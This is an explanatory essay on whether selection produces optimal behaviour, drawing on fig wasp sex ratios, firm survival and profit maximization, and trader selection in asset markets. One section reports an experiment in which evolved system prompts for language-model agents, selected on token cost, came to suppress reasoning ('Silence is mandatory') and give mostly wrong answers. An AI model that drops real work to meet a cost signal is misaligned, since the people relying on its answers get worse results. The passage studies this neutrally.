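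Ancestry is another possible confounder. If related species have similar sex ratios because they inherited them, 15 species amount to fewer than 15 independent tests. Herre, Machado and West found little or no connection between the wasps' family tree and their sex ratios. Greeff and Kjellberg cite a later comparison that did suggest an effect, and note that lone mothers in the genus *Ceratosolen* produce a much higher proportion of sons than lone mothers in *Pegoscapus*.

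### Averages and individual mothers

The chapter by Herre, Machado and West appeared in a volume edited by the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober, who had set a stricter standard for this kind of evidence. Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, distinguished three claims about a trait:

- Natural selection played some role in its evolution.
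- Natural selection was an important cause of its evolution.
- Natural selection is a sufficient explanation of it, and the trait is the best of the locally available options.

Orzack and Sober took adaptationism to be the view that the third claim is true of most traits above the molecular level. To test it for one trait, a researcher builds a model in which selection is the only force, leaving out mutation, chance and genetic constraints, and checks whether adding them would significantly improve the predictions. Checking only that a trait changes in the predicted direction can't distinguish the third claim from the second. Orzack and Sober called such qualitative testing "a very weak scientific exercise at best".

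They also required data on individuals. Suppose the theory predicts 25% sons, but half of the mothers lay 10% sons and the other half lay 40%. The average matches the prediction, yet no mother is behaving optimally. Selection might explain the average while something else explains the differences between mothers. Most fig wasp studies count all the offspring in a fig together, so they don't show each mother's sex ratio. Greeff and Kjellberg add that nobody has measured whether differences between fig wasp mothers are heritable, which would show whether selection is complete.

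Greeff and Newman did obtain individual data. They put two mothers of the species *Platyscapa awekei* into each fig, then genotyped 2,489 offspring from 28 figs to work out which mother had produced each one. In theory, the mother with more offspring should have the smaller share of sons. They compared a model in which a mother responds only to the size of her own clutch with one in which she also responds to the size of the other mother's. The second model explained the data 36 times better. This is impressive precision for an insect, but large clutches still contained fewer sons than the optimum, and the median loss of fitness was about 1%.

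### Too many daughters

Hamilton found a similar discrepancy in his own fig wasp data. There were fewer sons than the theory predicted, and he wrote in 1979 that "either the facts are misleading or the theory needs to be modified". Greeff and Kjellberg find the same shortfall across species. With two mothers in a fig, 16 of 24 species had a smaller share of sons than the formula predicts, and with three mothers, 17 of 20 did. The average shortfall was 1.5 percentage points with two mothers and 4.3 with three.

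The number of mothers counted in a fig may be misleading. Some figs contain two wasp species that look alike, so two mothers that seem to be competing may belong to different species, and each should then behave almost as if she were alone. Mothers also fight, sometimes lethally in the species that Hamilton studied, so some of the mothers he counted may have laid few eggs or none.

Deaths among the young are a more general difficulty. The theory predicts the sex ratio among eggs, but researchers count adults. They long assumed the difference was small, but Greeff and Kjellberg report that mortality typically exceeds 10%, and in *Kradibia tentacularis* estimates run from 30% to 52%. If both sexes die at the same rate, this only adds noise. In *Ceratosolen fusciceps*, however, one study found that 23% of male larvae died, compared with less than 7% of female larvae. If a mother lays the optimal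 3/14 of sons and then suffers those losses, the adults that emerge will be about 18% male, a bigger shortfall from the optimum than the average observed with two mothers. But another species seems to lose more daughters than sons, so deaths can't yet account for the general pattern.

These possibilities weaken the evidence both for and against the wasps fitting the theory. If the number of mothers, the number of eggs and the level of inbreeding are all uncertain, a close match between theory and data may also be accidental. Greeff and Kjellberg say that no species fits both the formula's predictions and its assumptions.

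### Sons first

A more serious challenge comes from how the wasps arrive at their sex ratios. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps*, used ether to kill mothers of five species an hour after they began laying. Between 66% and 70% of their offspring were male, compared with 14% to 21% for mothers that lived out their lives. So the mothers lay mostly sons at first and mostly daughters afterwards.

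This habit can produce much of the predicted pattern without any response to other mothers. Imagine a fig with room for 200 eggs and a species whose mothers always lay 20 sons before any daughters. A lone mother lays 20 sons and 180 daughters, or 10% sons. Two mothers have room for 100 eggs each, so each lays 20 sons and 80 daughters, or 20% sons. With four mothers the share is 40%. The share rises because crowding leaves each mother room for fewer daughters. These figures are close to the typical observed ones, although no mother in the example detects how many others there are.

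Wang and colleagues attribute the whole rise in their five species to interference of this kind. Interference can't be the whole explanation in every species, because in about half of those that Greeff and Kjellberg review, mothers each lay more sons, in absolute numbers, when they share a fig. In two of these species, experimenters added a second mother that they had prevented from leaving offspring, either by cutting off her egg-laying organ or by irradiating her. The first mother still produced more sons than usual. Zhang, Dunn and Wang (2020), in *Egg load is a cue for offspring sex ratio adjustment*, conclude that mothers of *C. fusciceps* also adjust their sex ratio to the number of eggs they are carrying.

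A simple rule does not exclude selection either, since selection may have favoured the rule itself and tuned how many sons come first. The rule works well in several situations. For example, a mother who arrives late or loses out to a stronger rival lays a small clutch, and because sons come first, their share is high, roughly as the theory predicts. Three genera that last shared an ancestor more than 70 million years ago all lay sons first. Some models assume that mothers always lay the same number of sons first and calculate the best number from how many mothers usually share a fig. These models describe lone mothers well in six species.

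The earlier finding about common and rare situations could also arise if selection tunes one rule to the figs that a species usually meets, since that rule will work best in those figs and worse in unusual ones. A close fit in common situations would then show that selection has acted, but not that it has shaped a separate optimal response to each number of mothers.

### What the right sex ratio is worth

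Greeff and Kjellberg calculated how much fitness a mother gains from each part of the predicted behaviour, assuming $F = 0.2$. If all other mothers lay 50% sons, a lone mother who lays 10% sons raises her fitness by 80%, because a lone mother's fitness is proportional to her number of daughters, and she has 90 per hundred eggs instead of 50. A mother who always lays 3/14 sons gains 57% when she is alone and 23% when she shares the fig with one other mother.

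Further refinement brings much less. A lone mother who moves from 3/14 to 10% sons has about 90 daughters per 100 eggs instead of 79, a gain of roughly 15%. In a fig with two mothers, controlling the number of sons precisely, rather than leaving the sex of each egg to chance, adds just over 1%. Small errors near the optimum make almost no difference. In the two-mother example, a mother with 210 eggs does best with 45 sons, but anything from 42 to 48 gives her 99.9% of the best possible result. The average shortfall with two mothers, 0.015, is about three sons in a clutch of that size.

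Fig wasp populations are large enough that selection would eventually remove even an error with a 0.01% disadvantage if the best number of sons stayed constant. But that number drops from 45 to 44 if the other mother lays five extra sons and eleven fewer eggs in total, and it also varies with fig size, clutch size and inbreeding.

The strong bias towards daughters is therefore the best-supported result. It raises fitness by tens of per cent, appears across the group, and follows from Hamilton's reasoning. In Orzack and Sober's terms, selection was an important cause of the wasps' sex ratios. The stronger claim, that selection is sufficient to explain them and that each mother is optimal, remains unproven. Greeff and Kjellberg find the evidence that selection shaped the adjustment to the number of mothers "not very convincing", partly because the gains are small and partly because other explanations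 work equally well. Pentz (2020), in *Adaptive and maladaptive sex ratios in a pollinating fig wasp*, is more favourable about one species, *Ceratosolen galili*. Its mothers lay more sons when a second mother is present and the fig still has room. Once three mothers fill the fig, crowding raises the share of sons further. Both situations are common in nature.

Selection can fail to produce the best sex ratio even when a situation is common and the stakes are high. Greeff, Mnguni and Warren (2025), in *Historical constraints and heterospecific interference lead to maladaptive sex ratio changes*, studied *Ceratosolen arabicus*, which shares the sycamore fig with *C. galili* and a more distantly related wasp. A mother whose only companion belongs to another species should keep to the sex ratio of a lone mother, because her sons still compete only with one another. About 30% of the figs that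 *C. arabicus* uses in the wild contain at least one of the other species. Yet when the researchers added a female of either species, *C. arabicus* mothers laid fewer eggs, and the missing eggs were daughters. The experiment had only 20 clutches, but the loss was large enough for Greeff and colleagues to call the behaviour maladaptive. They attribute it to the sons-first rule, under which crowding by any species has the same effect. Selection has not produced a rule that separates crowding by other species from crowding by *C. arabicus*, although one of the other two species has lived in sycamore figs for at least 4.5 million years.

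## Firms and the survival of profit maximizers

A fig wasp that produces too many sons has fewer grandchildren than her rivals, and her genes become rarer. The outcome is less certain for a firm that sets the wrong price, which may go bankrupt, shrink, copy a competitor or carry on for decades. Economists have nevertheless appealed to selection since about 1950 to defend their assumption that firms maximize profit.

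Models of profit-maximizing firms needed a defence because managers did not seem to do what the models described. In the textbook model, a firm expands output until one more unit would add as much to its costs as to its revenue. In 1939 Robert Hall and Charles Hitch argued that businessmen instead use a rule of thumb based on the full costs of production. The dispute continued in 1946, when Richard Lester attacked the textbook account and Fritz Machlup defended it. The economist Armen Alchian later called both positions "irrelevant" (quoted in Levallois 2008, *One Analogy Can Hide Another*). He thought managers' reasoning mattered less than which firms survived.

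### What Alchian, Enke and Friedman claimed

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, began by arguing that firms can't use "maximize profits" as an instruction when the future is uncertain. Any action has several possible outcomes, so if one investment has a higher average return and another has a lower risk of a large loss, neither is simply "the maximum". Afterwards, however, some firms have made money and others have not, and "those who realize positive profits are the survivors".

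Alchian illustrated this with travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so an economist who knows which one can predict where people will still be driving, although no traveller planned anything. If the petrol supplies move to another road, the pattern of travel changes. Alchian argued that a rise in wages similarly favours firms that use less labour per unit of capital, so the average surviving firm will use less labour even if every manager truthfully reports making no adjustment.

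Alchian argued that firms need positive profits to survive, which requires only that they do better than their actual competitors. This is a weaker claim than that survivors maximize profit. He wrote that the fastest runner wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf". Long survival does not prove skill either. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm that has lasted a century may also have been lucky, and nobody can judge this without knowing how many firms started.

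Stephen Enke, a colleague who had urged Alchian to write the paper, made a stronger claim in 1951. He argued that where firms compete actively, only those that have "almost or completely" optimized will earn enough to survive in the long run (quoted in Blume and Easley, 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*). Economists could then predict the behaviour of the whole industry as if every firm knew how to maximize its profit. Enke excluded isolated monopolies, which can survive even if badly run because customers have nowhere else to go.

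Suppose three bakeries make a loaf for $3, $4 and $5, and the best possible method would cost $2. At a price of $4.50, the first two survive. If the first expands until the price falls to $3, it is the only survivor, but its costs are still 50% higher than they need to be. Enke's conclusion follows only if some bakery has found the $2 method and can expand enough to push the price down to $2. Alchian thought that equating positive profit with maximum profit by appealing to perfect competition relied on "a very implausible assumption".

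Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that firms will gain resources if their behaviour is consistent with maximizing returns and will tend to lose them if it is not, even if that behaviour comes from habit or chance. He therefore thought economists could accept profit maximization largely on the judgement that it "summarizes appropriately the conditions for survival". He went further than Alchian, who expected selection to push firms in a predictable direction after a change in wages or taxes but doubted that they would reach the optimum.

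Tjalling Koopmans objected in 1957 that if economists believe in profit maximization because of selection, they should put selection into their models. They could then find out when it produces maximizers instead of assuming that it does. Later research took up his suggestion.

Biology and economics may not provide independent evidence, given the origins of Alchian's argument. He said in 1953 that his theory "stands independently of the biological analogy", which he had added because readers of a draft thought it would help. Levallois traces the argument's logic to statistical mechanics, the physics of large populations of particles. But Alchian had also learned statistics through the work of R. A. Fisher, who formulated the fundamental theorem of natural selection. The two fields therefore shared a statistical way of thinking about populations before anyone compared their conclusions.

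### Growth out of retained earnings

Selection favours a type of firm only if successful firms gain market share. In the models of Sidney Winter, and of Richard Nelson and Winter, they do this by reinvesting their earnings. A more profitable firm grows faster, so its way of doing business accounts for an increasing share of the industry's output without the firm having to reproduce.

If two firms start at equal size, reinvest all their earnings and have returns of 10% and 8% a year, the more profitable firm's share of their combined size rises to 71% after fifty years and 86% after a hundred. The shares follow the replicator equation, with a firm's growth rate as its fitness. This shift takes longer than most managers' careers and longer than many technologies last.

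Nelson and Winter obtained long-run profit maximization in a model where prices were fixed and all firms had access to the same technology, so one decision rule was always the most profitable. They saw that the most profitable rule could change if prices changed, because the ranking of rules can depend on market conditions.

In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) built a model in which firms' growth changes the prices they face. Firms must buy their inputs with money kept from earlier sales, and each owner decides how much to keep in the firm and how much to spend. Blume and Easley proved that a firm disappears if its return is consistently lower than that of a profit-maximizing firm whose owner is equally patient.

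Selection in this model favours the fastest-growing firms, which are the most profitable ones only if owners are equally patient and so reinvest the same share of revenue. In their examples, each owner reinvests a constant fraction $\beta$ of revenue, so a firm with capital $k$ and revenue $\rho$ per dollar invested has $\beta\rho k$ to invest in the next period. Suppose one firm has $\rho = 1.10$ and its owner reinvests 95%, while another has $\rho = 1.08$ and its owner reinvests 98%. The first grows by 4.5% per period and the second by 5.8%, so the less profitable firm takes over.

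Competition cannot eliminate either of two firms that are each the only producer of a different good, however badly they are run, because the price of each good would rise without limit as its output fell to zero. This supports Enke's exclusion of isolated monopolies.

### Prices that never settle

Even when only profit maximizers survive, the market as a whole may not behave as the standard model predicts. Blume and Easley proved that if the market in their model settles down, it reaches the textbook competitive equilibrium, under conditions that include a profit-maximizing firm for every available technology. But they also found that the market may never settle down.

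In the simplest example, two firms buy the same input. Firm 1 turns each unit into 1 unit of good $x$ and 0.1 of good $y$, and firm 2 turns it mostly into $y$. Consumers want the two goods together, roughly as people want left and right shoes. If firm 1 has too much capital, it produces so much $x$ that the price of $x$ collapses and the firm makes a large loss. Firm 2 now has more capital, so in the next period there is too much $y$ and firm 2 makes the loss.

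These swings die out only if consumers substitute readily enough between the two goods. In the example, the parameter $r$ measures this substitution, with lower values meaning less of it. The market converges to equilibrium when $r$ is above −1.49, the value at which a 1% change in relative prices changes the proportions people buy by about 0.4%. Below −1.49, the swings continue. With $r = -2$, for example, firm 1 alternates between buying about 36% and 79% of the input, while its equilibrium share is about 54%. At still lower values, the cycle lengthens and then becomes chaotic.

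Selection can even remove the efficient firms. Blume and Easley added two less specialized producers to a similar market. One, firm 4, makes 0.3 units of $x$ and 0.7 of $y$ from a unit of input. If firm 1 took 0.3 of that unit and firm 2 took the rest, together they would make 0.335 of $x$ and 0.73 of $y$, which is more of both. Yet when consumers substitute very little between the goods, only the two inefficient firms survive. One reason is that capital compounds, so large swings slow its growth. A firm that gains 60% and then loses 50% has 80% of its original capital, although its average return was positive. The specialists' capital swings more than that of the firms that make some of each good.

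An entrepreneur who enters this market with the better technology and a third of the market's capital will lose that capital. But if the two efficient firms merged, they could divide their capital sensibly between the goods and would drive the others out. The market selects individual firms, but here efficiency depends on the combination of firms. Population geneticists face a similar difficulty when a gene's effect depends on which other genes accompany it.

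Outside investors might prevent these cycles by refusing to fund a firm that is about to make a loss. Blume and Easley agree that investors with correct expectations would never fund a badly run firm, but then such firms would never operate, and there would be none for selection to eliminate. Investors with mistaken expectations may keep badly run firms going, and the outcome then depends on whether those investors themselves survive.

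### Maximizing profit without surviving

Blume and Easley's firms face no random losses. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, added randomness and reached a result more damaging to Friedman. In their model, a firm holds a stock of capital, its earnings fluctuate randomly, and it fails if the stock falls to zero. The owner can withdraw money at any time, and profit is the expected total of these withdrawals, with later ones counting for less.

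Keeping a dollar in the firm helps protect it against a run of losses but delays the owner's payout. As the reserve grows, extra protection becomes less valuable, so the most profitable policy is to withdraw nothing while capital is below some level $b^*$ and to pay out everything above it. The reserve therefore never exceeds $b^*$, and a long enough run of losses eventually exhausts it. Dutta and Radner proved that a profit maximizer is certain to fail and that its expected lifetime is finite.

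A more cautious owner can avoid this. Suppose average earnings are $m$ a year with variance $s$, the owner withdraws a fixed amount $w$ that is less than $m$, and the firm starts with capital $y$. The probability that it never fails is

$$1 - e^{-2(m-w)y/s}.$$

If the firm earns an average of $10 million a year, with a standard deviation of $10 million (so that $s = 100$), and its owner withdraws $8 million a year, initial capital of $50 million gives it an 86% chance of surviving forever. With $100 million, the chance is 98%. The reserve tends to grow because the owner withdraws less than the firm earns on average.

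Investors might still prefer to fund only profit maximizers. Dutta and Radner show that they will if anyone can instantly copy the most productive firm in unlimited numbers. Otherwise, firms differ in how much they could pay investors. If the best firm could offer $1.50 in value for every dollar invested, and the market requires only $1.20, its owner can use the difference to make the firm safer. When new firms keep entering, firms that can last forever accumulate while profit maximizers keep failing, so the maximizers' share of all firms falls towards zero.

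The maximizers' share can fall very slowly. If each year adds 100 profit maximizers, which last twenty years on average, and five firms that never fail, the number of maximizers levels off at about 2,000, and the permanent firms take 400 years to match it. Dutta and Radner's theorem is about the eventual composition of a market, so it doesn't show that maximizers are already rare in any actual industry. Dutta and Radner also left out takeovers, which might remove an owner who accumulates too much capital.

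In this model, a profit maximizer whose capital is nearly exhausted chooses the safest projects relative to their return, just as an owner concerned only with survival would. The two differ when the firm is doing well, because the profit maximizer pays out money that the survival-focused owner keeps. Selection therefore favours owners who protect their firms more and hold larger reserves than a profit maximizer would. An economist who saw the survivors hoarding capital could not infer that they were maximizing profit.

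### Relative and absolute success

Alchian wrote that a firm's position relative to its actual competitors is crucial. In a market with few firms, improving that position can require giving up profit. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, called such behaviour "spiteful". A spiteful firm lowers its own chance of survival but lowers its competitors' chances more, so it is more likely to survive than they are.

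Two firms with no costs sell the same product at a price of 12 minus their total output. At the Nash equilibrium, each produces 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If one firm increases its output to 6 while the other stays at 4, the price falls to 2. The first firm's profit falls to 12, but its rival's falls further, to 8, so the first firm now earns more than its rival.

Let the two outputs be $q_1$ and $q_2$. The first firm's lead is then

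$$(12 - q_1 - q_2)(q_1 - q_2).$$

If the second firm produces 6, this becomes $-(q_1-6)^2$, which is never positive. So no output beats 6, and if each firm only wants to be ahead, both will produce 6. The price is then zero and neither earns anything. Amir, Evstigneev and Zhitlukhin (2025), in *Contest vs. Competition in Cournot Duopoly*, call this "Schaffer's paradox". They compare ordinary profit maximization with a contest for a fixed prize, and find that the contest leads to the perfectly competitive outcome, with zero profits. Customers do better, because they get 12 units instead of 8.

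An economist cannot choose a model just from the claim that "the successful firm survives." Firms that produce 4 do best against each other if survival depends on absolute profit, but firms that produce 6 do best if it depends on earning more than rivals. The two standards favor nearly the same output in a market with thousands of small sellers, because one seller's output hardly affects anyone else.

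Spite can also be profitable over a longer period. Suppose each firm must earn 10 a year to cover its fixed costs. After the first firm moves to 6 units, it still covers its costs, but its rival loses 2 a year. Once the rival fails, the survivor can keep selling 6 units, now at a price of 6, and earn 36 a year. A model in which firms maximize this year's profit would not predict this strategy, but one in which they maximize profit over many years might. Unless the economist fixes the period in advance, almost any aggressive behaviour can look like maximization afterwards.

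### Evidence from real firms

Firms in the same industry differ widely in productivity, which suggests that competition does not quickly remove inefficient ones. Chad Syverson's 2011 survey, *What Determines Productivity?*, reported that within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same measured inputs as one at the 10th. Some of this gap may come from unmeasured differences in workers or equipment. A less productive firm could also be doing the best it can with the technology it has, so the gap is better evidence against rapid selection for efficiency than against profit maximization.

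Slow adjustment is one explanation. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, a survey of evolutionary research on management, describes simulations of competing organizations that took a very long time to approach a steady state. Weaker strategies often survived if they became established early. The survey also covers William Barnett's theory that size protects large organizations from failure even when they compete badly. As the theory predicts, large survivors turned out to be weaker competitors.

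Success in a market also depends on more than efficient production. Most data sets record only a plant's revenue, so a plant that charges high prices looks productive. In a 2008 study, Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Syverson examined plants making eleven fairly uniform products, such as ready-mixed concrete and block ice, using data on both physical output and prices. Plants that produced more from their inputs tended to charge less. Both efficiency and strong demand helped plants survive, but differences in demand mattered more. The market was selecting on profitability, as Friedman's argument requires, but profitable plants were not necessarily efficient.

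In 2008, Ali Hortaçsu and Steven Puller compared firms' decisions with the most profitable ones available, which neither study above does. They studied the Texas electricity market, where firms submitted schedules of how much power they would supply at each price. They estimated each firm's costs and used them to calculate its most profitable bid. Firms with a lot of power to sell came close to that bid. Small firms asked for prices that rose too steeply with quantity, so they sold less than they profitably could have, but they stayed in the market.

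The optimizing model fits better where more money is at stake, which either selection or deliberate effort could produce. The pattern resembles that of the fig wasps, which are closest to the predicted optimum in the situations they meet most often, but deliberate effort may explain it better than selection does. A large firm gains more dollars from better bidding, so it has more reason to pay for skilled traders. Survival depends instead on the size of a loss relative to the firm's resources, and a mistake that costs a small firm few dollars may still be a large share of its profit. Most electricity in Texas also changed hands under contracts outside this market, so poor bidding in it need not have threatened a firm's existence.

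Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow found a more surprising mistake in a 2019 study of American grocery, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains. Most chains charge nearly the same price for a product in all their stores, although customers are much more sensitive to price in some areas than in others. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated this sensitivity from sales and calculated that the median chain was giving up about $16 million a year in profit by not charging the best price for each store. But differences in average prices between chains were broadly consistent with maximizing profit.

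Retailers mentioned inertia and concern for their brand as reasons for uniform prices. If the brand concern is justified, the policy is less of a mistake than the calculation suggests, since customers might resent paying more than people in the next town. If it is a mistake, Alchian's race helps explain how it lasts. A chain is at no disadvantage against rivals that make the same mistake, and selection cannot favour flexible pricing until some chain tries it.

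### A simulated market of language models

Selection is hard to separate from foresight in real industries, because managers plan, learn and hire advisers. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, removed foresight by design. Their firms were agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic language model, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each task. Nobody told the agents how the market worked or that they could go bankrupt, and they had no memory or feedback.

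Each run had twenty agents and lasted 25 rounds. In every round, all the agents got the same arithmetic problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers. An agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they produced. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters chose one of the five most profitable survivors at random, had the model write a variation of that agent's prompt, and gave it to a replacement. They ran each market ten times.

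Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market where wrong answers were expensive. In the market where tokens were expensive, it fell from 37% to 10%, and average use fell from 309 tokens to 160. The surviving prompts in the first market contained instructions to work step by step and double-check calculations. Those in the second contained instructions not to show any reasoning, and one included the line "Silence is mandatory". Working through a long multiplication takes tokens, so selection for brevity also selected for wrong answers, although the market put no price on accuracy.

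The rewriting could have caused some of these changes without any selection. To check, Pilgrim and colleagues ran a neutral version with no money, in which they removed two agents at random each round and copied the prompts of randomly chosen survivors. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, this rise was not statistically significant, but it suggests that the model tends to write more careful prompts when asked to vary them. Selection may therefore account for only about half of the rise in the first market, though final accuracy there was still significantly higher than in the neutral runs. The second market demonstrates selection more clearly, because selection had to overcome any such tendency there.

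Under the payment rules, an agent that is right 37% of the time loses an average of 215 units a round in the accuracy market, while one that is right 94% of the time gains 70. In the token market, an agent that uses 309 tokens loses 209 a round, and one that uses 160 still loses 60. After 25 rounds, then, the average agent in the token market was still heading for bankruptcy. Selection had favoured agents that lost money more slowly. Alchian expected competition to produce this kind of relative improvement, which is much less than Friedman wanted to assume.

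The experimenters themselves wrote the rules for removing and copying agents, and they describe the design as close to an evolutionary algorithm, a search method that repeatedly varies and selects candidate solutions. They used one model and one kind of task, and the agents did not trade with each other. Real firms can save money, lobby for protection or buy a competitor, but these agents could affect their survival only through their answers, so the experiment could not have produced agents that protect themselves or gather resources in any other way.

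## Traders and the survival of accurate beliefs

Asset markets allow cleaner theorems about selection than product markets do, because a trader's wealth both measures their success and determines how much their opinion affects the price. In 1964 the economist Paul Cootner made the same argument about beliefs that Friedman had made about firms: traders who forecast consistently better than average would accumulate wealth, which would give their forecasts more weight and bring prices closer to true values.

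Economists need an argument of this kind because they can predict very little about prices from rationality alone. A rational trader, in the usual sense, maximizes expected utility given certain beliefs and updates those beliefs as evidence arrives, but the beliefs can be badly wrong. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) shows that even in a very simple economy, almost any pattern of prices is consistent with everyone being rational. To predict that prices will be right, economists must either assume that traders have accurate beliefs or show that traders with inaccurate beliefs lose their money.

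### Betting for growth

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 and a bookmaker pays even money. A bettor who wants to maximize expected wealth should stake everything on heads every time, because each dollar staked returns $1.20 on average. Starting from $1, this bettor's expected wealth after ten rounds is $6.19. But all of that average comes from the 0.6% chance of ten heads in a row, which leaves the bettor with $1,024, while a single tails leaves the bettor with nothing.

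In 1956 John Kelly proposed maximizing the growth rate of wealth instead. A bettor who stakes a fraction $f$ of current wealth ends the round with $1+f$ or $1-f$ times as much, so the average growth rate is

$$g(f) = 0.6\ln(1+f) + 0.4\ln(1-f).$$

The growth rate is largest when $f$ is 0.2, where wealth grows by about 2% a round. If the bettor stakes more than about 39% of their wealth, it shrinks in the long run, even though every bet is favourable. The growth rate falls without limit as $f$ approaches 1, so a bettor who follows the Kelly rule never risks everything. This caution comes from compounding, since wealth can't grow again once it reaches zero, and the formula puts no value on survival for its own sake.

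### A market with two beliefs

Market prices depend on the traders, whereas a bookmaker's odds are fixed in advance. In each round of Blume and Easley's main example, one security pays $1 if an event happens and another pays $1 if it doesn't. Each trader divides their investment between the two in proportion to their beliefs, which is the Kelly rule for this market. The price of the first security then equals the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) models election markets similarly, weighting each trader's belief by the dollars the trader commits.

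Let the true chance of the event be 0.6. One trader believes 0.6, another believes 0.5, and they start with equal wealth, so the price is 0.55. If the event happens, the accurate trader gains 9% and the other loses 9%. If it doesn't, the accurate trader loses 11% and the other gains 11%. The price changes as wealth moves, but it cancels out of the ratio of the two fortunes. In every round, that ratio rises by 20% if the event happens and falls by 20% if it doesn't. Its average growth rate is therefore

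$$0.6\ln 1.2 + 0.4\ln 0.8 \approx 0.020.$$

Gaining 2% a round on the other trader, the accurate trader needs about 230 rounds to become a hundred times richer. The less accurate trader can still be ahead by luck, with a 37% chance after ten rounds and about a 6% chance after 230. Smaller errors take much longer to produce a large wealth gap. If the second trader believed 0.55, halving the error, a hundredfold lead would take about 900 rounds.

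The number of years this takes depends on how often bets pay out. 230 rounds take less than a year with one bet per trading day, but more than 900 years with one bet per American presidential election. The strength-of-selection test therefore predicts more accurate prices where bets pay out often, although frequent results also help traders learn.

The wealth shares in this example obey the replicator equation. Blume and Easley point out that the shares also change exactly as the probabilities of a Bayesian who treated the traders' beliefs as rival hypotheses would. The price therefore moves as if one observer were learning from experience, although neither trader changes their beliefs.

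Selection of this kind can't find a belief that nobody holds, and it can make prices worse. Suppose the true probability of an event is 0.6. One trader has 60% of the wealth and believes the probability is 0.5, while another has 40% and believes it is 0.75. Their errors cancel, so the price is 0.6. But 0.5 is the better belief by the measure that determines how fast wealth grows, so the first trader gradually takes all the wealth and the price moves to 0.5. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes this point about standard models of market selection, in which the success of the most accurate trader removes any accuracy that came from balancing opposite biases.

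### Rational traders who lose

Blume and Easley's first theorem, from 1992, covers traders with almost any rule for saving and investing, whether or not the rule comes from maximizing anything. The market selects for the expected growth rate of a trader's share of total wealth. If one trader's rule always gives the highest rate, that trader eventually owns everything. A trader has such a rule if they save at least as large a fraction of their wealth as anyone else and divide their savings according to the true probabilities.

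Many rational traders follow other rules, and they can lose to traders whose behaviour no rational person would choose. The extreme case is a trader who cares only about expected wealth. Suppose this trader knows that the chance of the event is 0.6 and has a tenth of the wealth, while a trader who believes the chance is 0.5 has the rest. If the first trader bets everything on the event, the price is 0.55, still below 0.6, so the bet maximizes expected wealth. If the event then fails to happen, the trader with the wrong belief owns the whole market.

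Selection here favours traders who maximize the growth of their wealth share, so economists can't use the theorem to justify a model in which traders maximize expected wealth.

### When accurate beliefs win

Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, reached a conclusion closer to Cootner's by letting traders choose how much to save. Among equally patient traders, those who predict accurately become the most prosperous, and the others are driven out of the market. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to complete markets in general, where only patience and beliefs determine who survives. Attitudes to risk don't matter, provided that traders with almost nothing left value a little more wealth so highly that they never stake everything. This condition excludes traders who care only about expected wealth.

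Over 1,000 rounds, a trader who believes an event has a 0.5 chance of occurring in each round considers 600 or more occurrences practically impossible, and will sell claims that pay in that case very cheaply. A trader who believes the chance is 0.6 will buy them, and will sell claims that pay if the event occurs only about 500 times. Each trader gives up wealth in futures that seem impossible in exchange for wealth in futures that seem likely. When the event occurs close to 600 times, the accurate trader holds the valuable claims.

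The theorem needs equal patience because a patient trader can make up for bad forecasts by saving more. Blume and Easley combine the two in a survival index,

$$s_i = \ln\beta_i - I_i.$$

$\beta_i$ measures the trader's patience, and in the two-belief example it is also the fraction of wealth the trader reinvests each round. $I_i$ measures how far the trader's belief is from the truth, and is 0.020 for a belief of 0.5 when the truth is 0.6. If a trader's index is below the highest in the market, that trader's share of the wealth shrinks toward zero. An accurate trader who reinvests 95% has an index of −0.051, while a trader who believes 0.5 and reinvests 98% has an index of −0.040. The mistaken trader therefore outlasts the accurate one, like the less profitable firm with the thriftier owner, and the price converges to 0.5.

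The price may never settle if no trader is accurate and two are equally far from the truth by this measure, such as traders who believe 0.5 and about 0.695. If those two are equally patient, each will at times own nearly everything, and the price will keep moving between their beliefs.

Complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible outcome, are necessary because an accurate trader needs a way to bet against other people's mistakes. Blume and Easley constructed a market with only one asset, which doubles investors' money each period. One trader knows this, but another believes that the asset triples it and so saves more. The accurate trader has no security for betting against a tripling. Although the two start with equal wealth, the accurate trader has less than 2% of their combined wealth after ten periods. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, but in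 a more elaborate version, the optimist vanishes once the missing security is added.

Optimists can also drive the price of an asset so high that accurate traders rationally prefer to spend their money now, which shrinks their share of the wealth. Beker and Chattopadhyay found in 2006 that in a market with only money and one risky asset, even a patient trader with correct beliefs can lose everything to others.

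The economy's total resources must also stay within fixed limits. If resources grow forever, attitudes to risk matter again because those attitudes also affect how much people want to save for a richer future. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) studies a growing economy in which some investors are wrong about the average growth rate. Even slight differences in preferences can allow an investor whose beliefs stay far from the truth to dominate.

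Some traders survive by avoiding bets. In a 2008 model by Scott Condie, cautious traders consider a range of probabilities and judge each investment by the worst of them. If the economy as a whole carries no risk, they can hold safe portfolios and survive, but they have no effect on prices. If the economy does carry risk, they either miss the reward for bearing it or invest as if they held pessimistic beliefs, and traders with accurate beliefs eventually replace them.

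### Noise traders

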